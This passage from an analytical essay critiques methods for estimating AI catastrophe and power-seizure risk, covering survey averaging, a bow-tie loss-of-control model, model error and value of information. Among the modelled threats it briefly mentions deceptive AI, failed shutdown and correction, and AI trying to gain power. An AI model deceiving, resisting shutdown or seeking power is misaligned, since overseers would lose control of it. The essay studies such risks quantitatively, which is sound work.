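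Bates took the method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), who in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* asked why nobody has found signs of alien civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. Researchers usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying single best guesses for seven factors, such as the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears. The paper uses a toy example to show how this can mislead. Nine factors each have a best guess of 0.1, so the chance of a civilisation at any one star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and an empty galaxy is all but impossible. But if each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the simulated galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make the product tiny.

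When "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" used its own estimates of the scientific uncertainty, the mean number of civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million and the median was 0.32. Rare draws with enormous numbers raised the mean. The paper concluded that an empty galaxy would not be surprising.

Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, asking for the probability of each of six steps based on Carlsmith's chain. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe, given that advanced AI is invented. When asked for the overall risk directly, respondents gave an average of 23.2%. Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, each combining one randomly chosen answer to each question, so that a single forecast could mix the views of six people. About half of these forecasts were below 3%, and their average was 1.6% when calculated as the *geometric mean of odds*. For this average,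 the analyst converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), takes the nth root of the product of the n odds, and converts the result back to a probability.

Readers objected that this average gives the wrong odds for a bet. One of them imagined a fair coin and a second coin that lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. A player wins if both coins land heads, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The correct probability for a single bet is the arithmetic mean, 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet is worth $5 on average, but someone who relied on the 9% would turn it down, expecting to lose $11 on average.

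For a given expected number of civilisations N, Sandberg and colleagues put the chance of an empty galaxy at about exp(−N). They took the arithmetic mean of that chance over all the draws, not a geometric mean. The reference case does the same with H in place of N. The mean of exp(−H) is a 92.5% chance of no seizure, so the mean chance of seizure is 7.5%. The geometric mean of odds would give about 2.9%, close to the median.

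Another criticism was that the simulation mixed answers from different people. Someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others, and mixing removes that pattern. Suppose one respondent gives each of six steps a probability of 10% and another gives each step 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the arithmetic mean to 2.6%, because most of the mixed forecasts contain at least one 10%. In reply, Bates calculated the results with each person's answers kept together.

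| Averaging method | Each person's answers kept together | Answers mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers almost halves the arithmetic mean, while switching to geometric averaging lowers it at least sixfold. Most of the surprising result therefore comes from the choice of average. For a decision, 17.3% summarises the survey better than 1.6%, and it is close to the figure Bates started with.

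Bates defended the geometric mean as a sensible default for combining forecasts, and it has done well in tests that pool many people's forecasts of the same event. As a compromise, one reader suggested pooling the experts' views on each input geometrically, then taking the arithmetic mean over the remaining uncertainty. The reference case already works this way, because each central value is the geometric midpoint of its range. Bates also considered the spread of the forecasts more important than any average, and this part of the essay holds up. A 7.5% risk calls for different research if the true figure could plausibly be 0.2% or 32% than if everyone agrees on 7.5%.

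### Narrow inputs and model error

A risk assessment posted in June 2026 found much less uncertainty. Its simulations gave a median probability of 12.8% for the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3–14.4%. The model is a *bow-tie diagram*, which places an unwanted event in the middle, its causes and the barriers against them on the left, and its consequences on the right. In the model, six threats could lead to loss of control, including deceptive AI and failed shutdown mechanisms. The model multiplies each threat's starting probability by the chance that all the barriers against it fail, then adds the six results to get the total risk.

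The interval is narrow partly because the input ranges are narrow. For example, the model assumes a 50% to 70% probability that training an AI to accept correction fails. According to the assessment, the literature contains no direct figure for many of these ranges, so they are inferred. The model also draws every input independently, so high values for some threats tend to offset low values for others in the sum.

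In the assessment's own sensitivity test, moving the starting probabilities of all six threats together to their low or high ends gives 8.2% or 17.9%, well outside the 90% interval. If every barrier also moves to its low or high end, the same formula gives about 4% or 30%. These wider ranges describe the uncertainty better, because an analyst who is too optimistic about one threat from AI is quite likely to be too optimistic about the others. The narrow interval mainly reflects the assumption of independence, although the assessment treats it as a sign of robustness.

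Even wide inputs leave out the possibility that the formula is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk is the probability of the event given that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance in that case, the true probability is just over one in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The flaw could be in the theory, in the model built from it or in the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in roughly 88% of spreadsheets in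 real use. The risk of such errors is a reason to check a simulated median against the one the formula gives directly.

Model error matters most for very small probabilities. Przeworski's rate for old democracies gave a four-year risk of 1 in 45,000. If his extrapolation has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the reference case's 2.8% applies when it is, the probability rises to about 1 in 700. For moderate probabilities, allowing for model error can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose the bow-tie model, which gives 12.8%, has a 20% chance of being wrong. The estimate falls to 10.4% if the risk in that case is 1%, and rises to 20% if it is 50%. Both results fall outside the published interval.

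The reference simulation has the same limitation. Its interval of 0.2–32% reflects uncertainty about three numbers, but not about whether they should be multiplied. Giving weight to a different form of model partly addresses this.

### A decomposition based on survey data

The variance shares of the reference case depend on ranges that one analyst chose. A survey can show how uncertain experts are and what they disagree about. No such survey seems to exist for power seizure, but Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) conducted one on the American economy for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. They examined whether economists disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve or about what capable AI would do to the economy.

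Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents also forecast outcomes such as economic growth, giving a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for the rapid scenario and for all scenarios together. Karger and colleagues fitted a distribution to each person's answers, pooled the distributions and divided the total variance into four parts. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, the parts were:

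| Source of variance | Within each scenario | Between scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 78.7% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists | 16.1% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about growth for a given level of AI progress accounts for 16.1% of the variance, and disagreement about AI progress accounts for only 0.3%. Economists did disagree about progress, with a quarter of them giving the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less and another quarter giving it 20% or more. Their disagreement has little effect on the growth forecasts because expected growth differs little between the scenarios. If growth is one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario, which had an average probability of 14%, the gap between the scenarios adds 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12, about 5% of the total variance of 2.23.

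Even if the rapid scenario had a 50% probability, that term would be only 0.25. A separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were much the same. Economists disagree more about effects over a longer period. Disagreement within scenarios makes up 40% of the variance for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, compared with 12% in 2030.

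Some of the disagreement about effects could come from economists interpreting the same scenario differently. Each scenario combines research, coding and robotics, so two economists who both assume "rapid" progress may imagine AI with different abilities. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because the written explanations showed a fairly consistent reading of the scenarios. They also dropped 11% to 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, because the forecasts were mathematically inconsistent.

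A similar survey on power seizure could ask experts for percentiles of the baseline, the multiplier and the window. The answers would be the first direct evidence on whether people who give low baselines tend to give high multipliers. In the reference case, the baseline and multiplier together account for 93% of the variance and the window for 7%. This resembles the economists' pattern, in which effects matter more than the speed of progress, but the resemblance is weak evidence because the reference ranges are assumptions.

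### Which input is worth researching

The *value of information* is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker learned something first. Suppose a safeguard would remove the whole risk of a power seizure during the window, but would cost the equivalent of a 5% chance of a seizure. The mean risk is 7.5%, so buying the safeguard gains 2.5 percentage points on average. But in 65% of the draws the true risk is below 5%, and the money would be better spent elsewhere. Someone who knew all three inputs before deciding would gain 4.6 points on average. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth up to 2.1 points, almost as much as the 2.5 points gained by buying the safeguard without it.

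The same calculation can be done for one input at a time. Learning the exact baseline would be worth about 1.4 points, the exact multiplier about 1.0 and the exact window about 0.1. Learning the window is worth so little because it would rarely change the decision. The safeguard would be a bad purchase only if the window were shorter than about 2.6 years, and the chance of that is 16%.

Better information about the inputs is most valuable when the decision about the safeguard is close. If the safeguard's cost equalled the expected loss from a 0.1% chance of a seizure, nearly every draw would justify it, and further study would be a waste of time. Perfect knowledge of the inputs would remove only 24% of the variance in whether a seizure happens. The rest is chance, because a country with a known 10% risk may or may not have a seizure.

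Real studies never give perfect knowledge, so an input's share has to be multiplied by the fraction of its variance that research could remove. The fractions in the next table are guesses for illustration.

| Input | Variance share | Fraction a study might remove | Range after the study | Reduction in total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55% | 20% | 0.012–0.41% a year | 11% |
| Multiplier | 38% | 40% | 2.9–35 | 15% |
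| Window | 7% | 50% | 2.5–6.5 years | 3.5% |

The baseline accounts for the largest share of the variance but may be the hardest to narrow. Scholars have studied coups and democratic breakdowns for decades, and another year of history would add only about 25 country-years to the 1,076 in which no old democracy failed.

Research on the multiplier has barely begun, so researchers could learn more from early studies. Davidson proposes contests for finding hidden loyalties. Researchers could also survey officers and officials about which orders they would refuse, and audit how much of a government's work already depends on AI. The range would still be wide, because none of this would reveal what a few powerful people intend.

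Bates reached a similar recommendation about AI takeover by comparing artificial forecasts below 3% with those above 35%. Whether people could contain an AI that was trying to gain power was one of the answers that best separated the two groups. The self-described experts also differed most from the full sample on this step, giving the AI an average 76% chance of succeeding, compared with 57% in the full sample. Bates argued that researchers had neglected this question in favour of when advanced AI would arrive.

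For power seizure, the multiplier looks like the best thing to research under these guesses. Studying the window becomes much more worthwhile if it could last anywhere from one to sixteen years. Halving the window's variance would then reduce the total variance by 11.5%, compared with 12.4% for the multiplier and 9.2% for the baseline. The most useful question about the window would be how long governments take to put safeguards in place, which forecasts of AI capabilities don't cover.
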